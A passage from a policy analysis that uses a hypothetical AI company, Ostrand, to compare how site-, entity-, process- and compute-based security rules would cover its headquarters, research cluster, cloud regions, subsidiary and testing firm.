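| Cloud regions | Probably, through the provider | Yes, both Ostrand and the provider | Ostrand's work there | Ostrand's frontier models there |
| Subsidiary | Only if it runs a large site | When it fine-tunes the model | Yes | No duty of its own |
| Testing firm | Only if it runs a large site | When it tests the model | No | No |

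All four rules cover the campus during a large training run. If a legislature cares only about those runs, it can choose whichever rule is easiest to check, which is arguably the site rule. The choice matters much more for the other five parts.

Headquarters is outside the site rule, although staff there decide what to train. The process and compute rules apply when staff work with a frontier model. Only the entity rule clearly covers the written training technique in the earlier example, because the technique isn't a model and storing it isn't one of the listed activities. A drafter could add "storing algorithmic secrets" to the process rule, but would then have to define secrets that no official has seen.

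The research cluster is a hard case because its work varies. It may train hundreds of tiny models from scratch one day and run the company's most capable model with access to code the next. The process and compute rules apply only on the second day, which saves Ostrand a lot of paperwork if someone reliably records the change. The entity rule applies on both days. That seems excessive for any single experiment but may be useful if the experiments together produce a major discovery. A light duty, such as a quarterly summary of important findings, would make that breadth easier to justify. Lowering the site limit to 10 MW would also cover the cluster, along with many buildings where no frontier AI work takes place.

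In the cloud regions, the rules assign responsibility differently. The site rule puts the duty on the cloud provider, which controls physical access and power but may not know which model Ostrand is running. The entity and compute rules put it on Ostrand, which can't secure the building. Under the process rule, both companies have duties because both store the weights. This fits the facts best, as long as the law specifies what each company must do, since otherwise each may assume the other is monitoring the machines.

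If Ostrand sold the campus to an investor and rented it back, the site rule would still apply, with the duty on whichever company operated the machines. The process and compute rules would apply to Ostrand as before. The entity rule would probably still apply too, because rent for training hardware is also development spending. But a smaller company near the $1 billion limit might fall below it by replacing one large purchase with several years of rent. Moving the training to many small rented clusters could take the work outside the site rule without changing how the other three rules apply.

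The subsidiary has no duty of its own under the compute rule, because it hasn't trained a frontier model. If it fine-tunes Ostrand's model and stores a copy, a thief could steal the weights from there as easily as from the campus. The entity rule covers the subsidiary because Ostrand controls it, and the process rule covers it because of the work it does. If Ostrand sold the subsidiary and kept sending it the same work, only the process rule would still apply to it directly.

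The testing firm is in that position already. It spends little, owns no large site and has trained no frontier model, but it may have access to a model months before the public does. The other three rules could cover it only indirectly, for example by requiring Ostrand to set security terms in the firm's contract. That would give Ostrand more control over a firm whose job is to find faults in Ostrand's models. But if a small firm had to meet a frontier laboratory's full obligations directly, it might stop testing. A process rule could instead require the firm to report a break-out and to secure any weights it holds, though it would hold none if it used the model only through Ostrand's servers.
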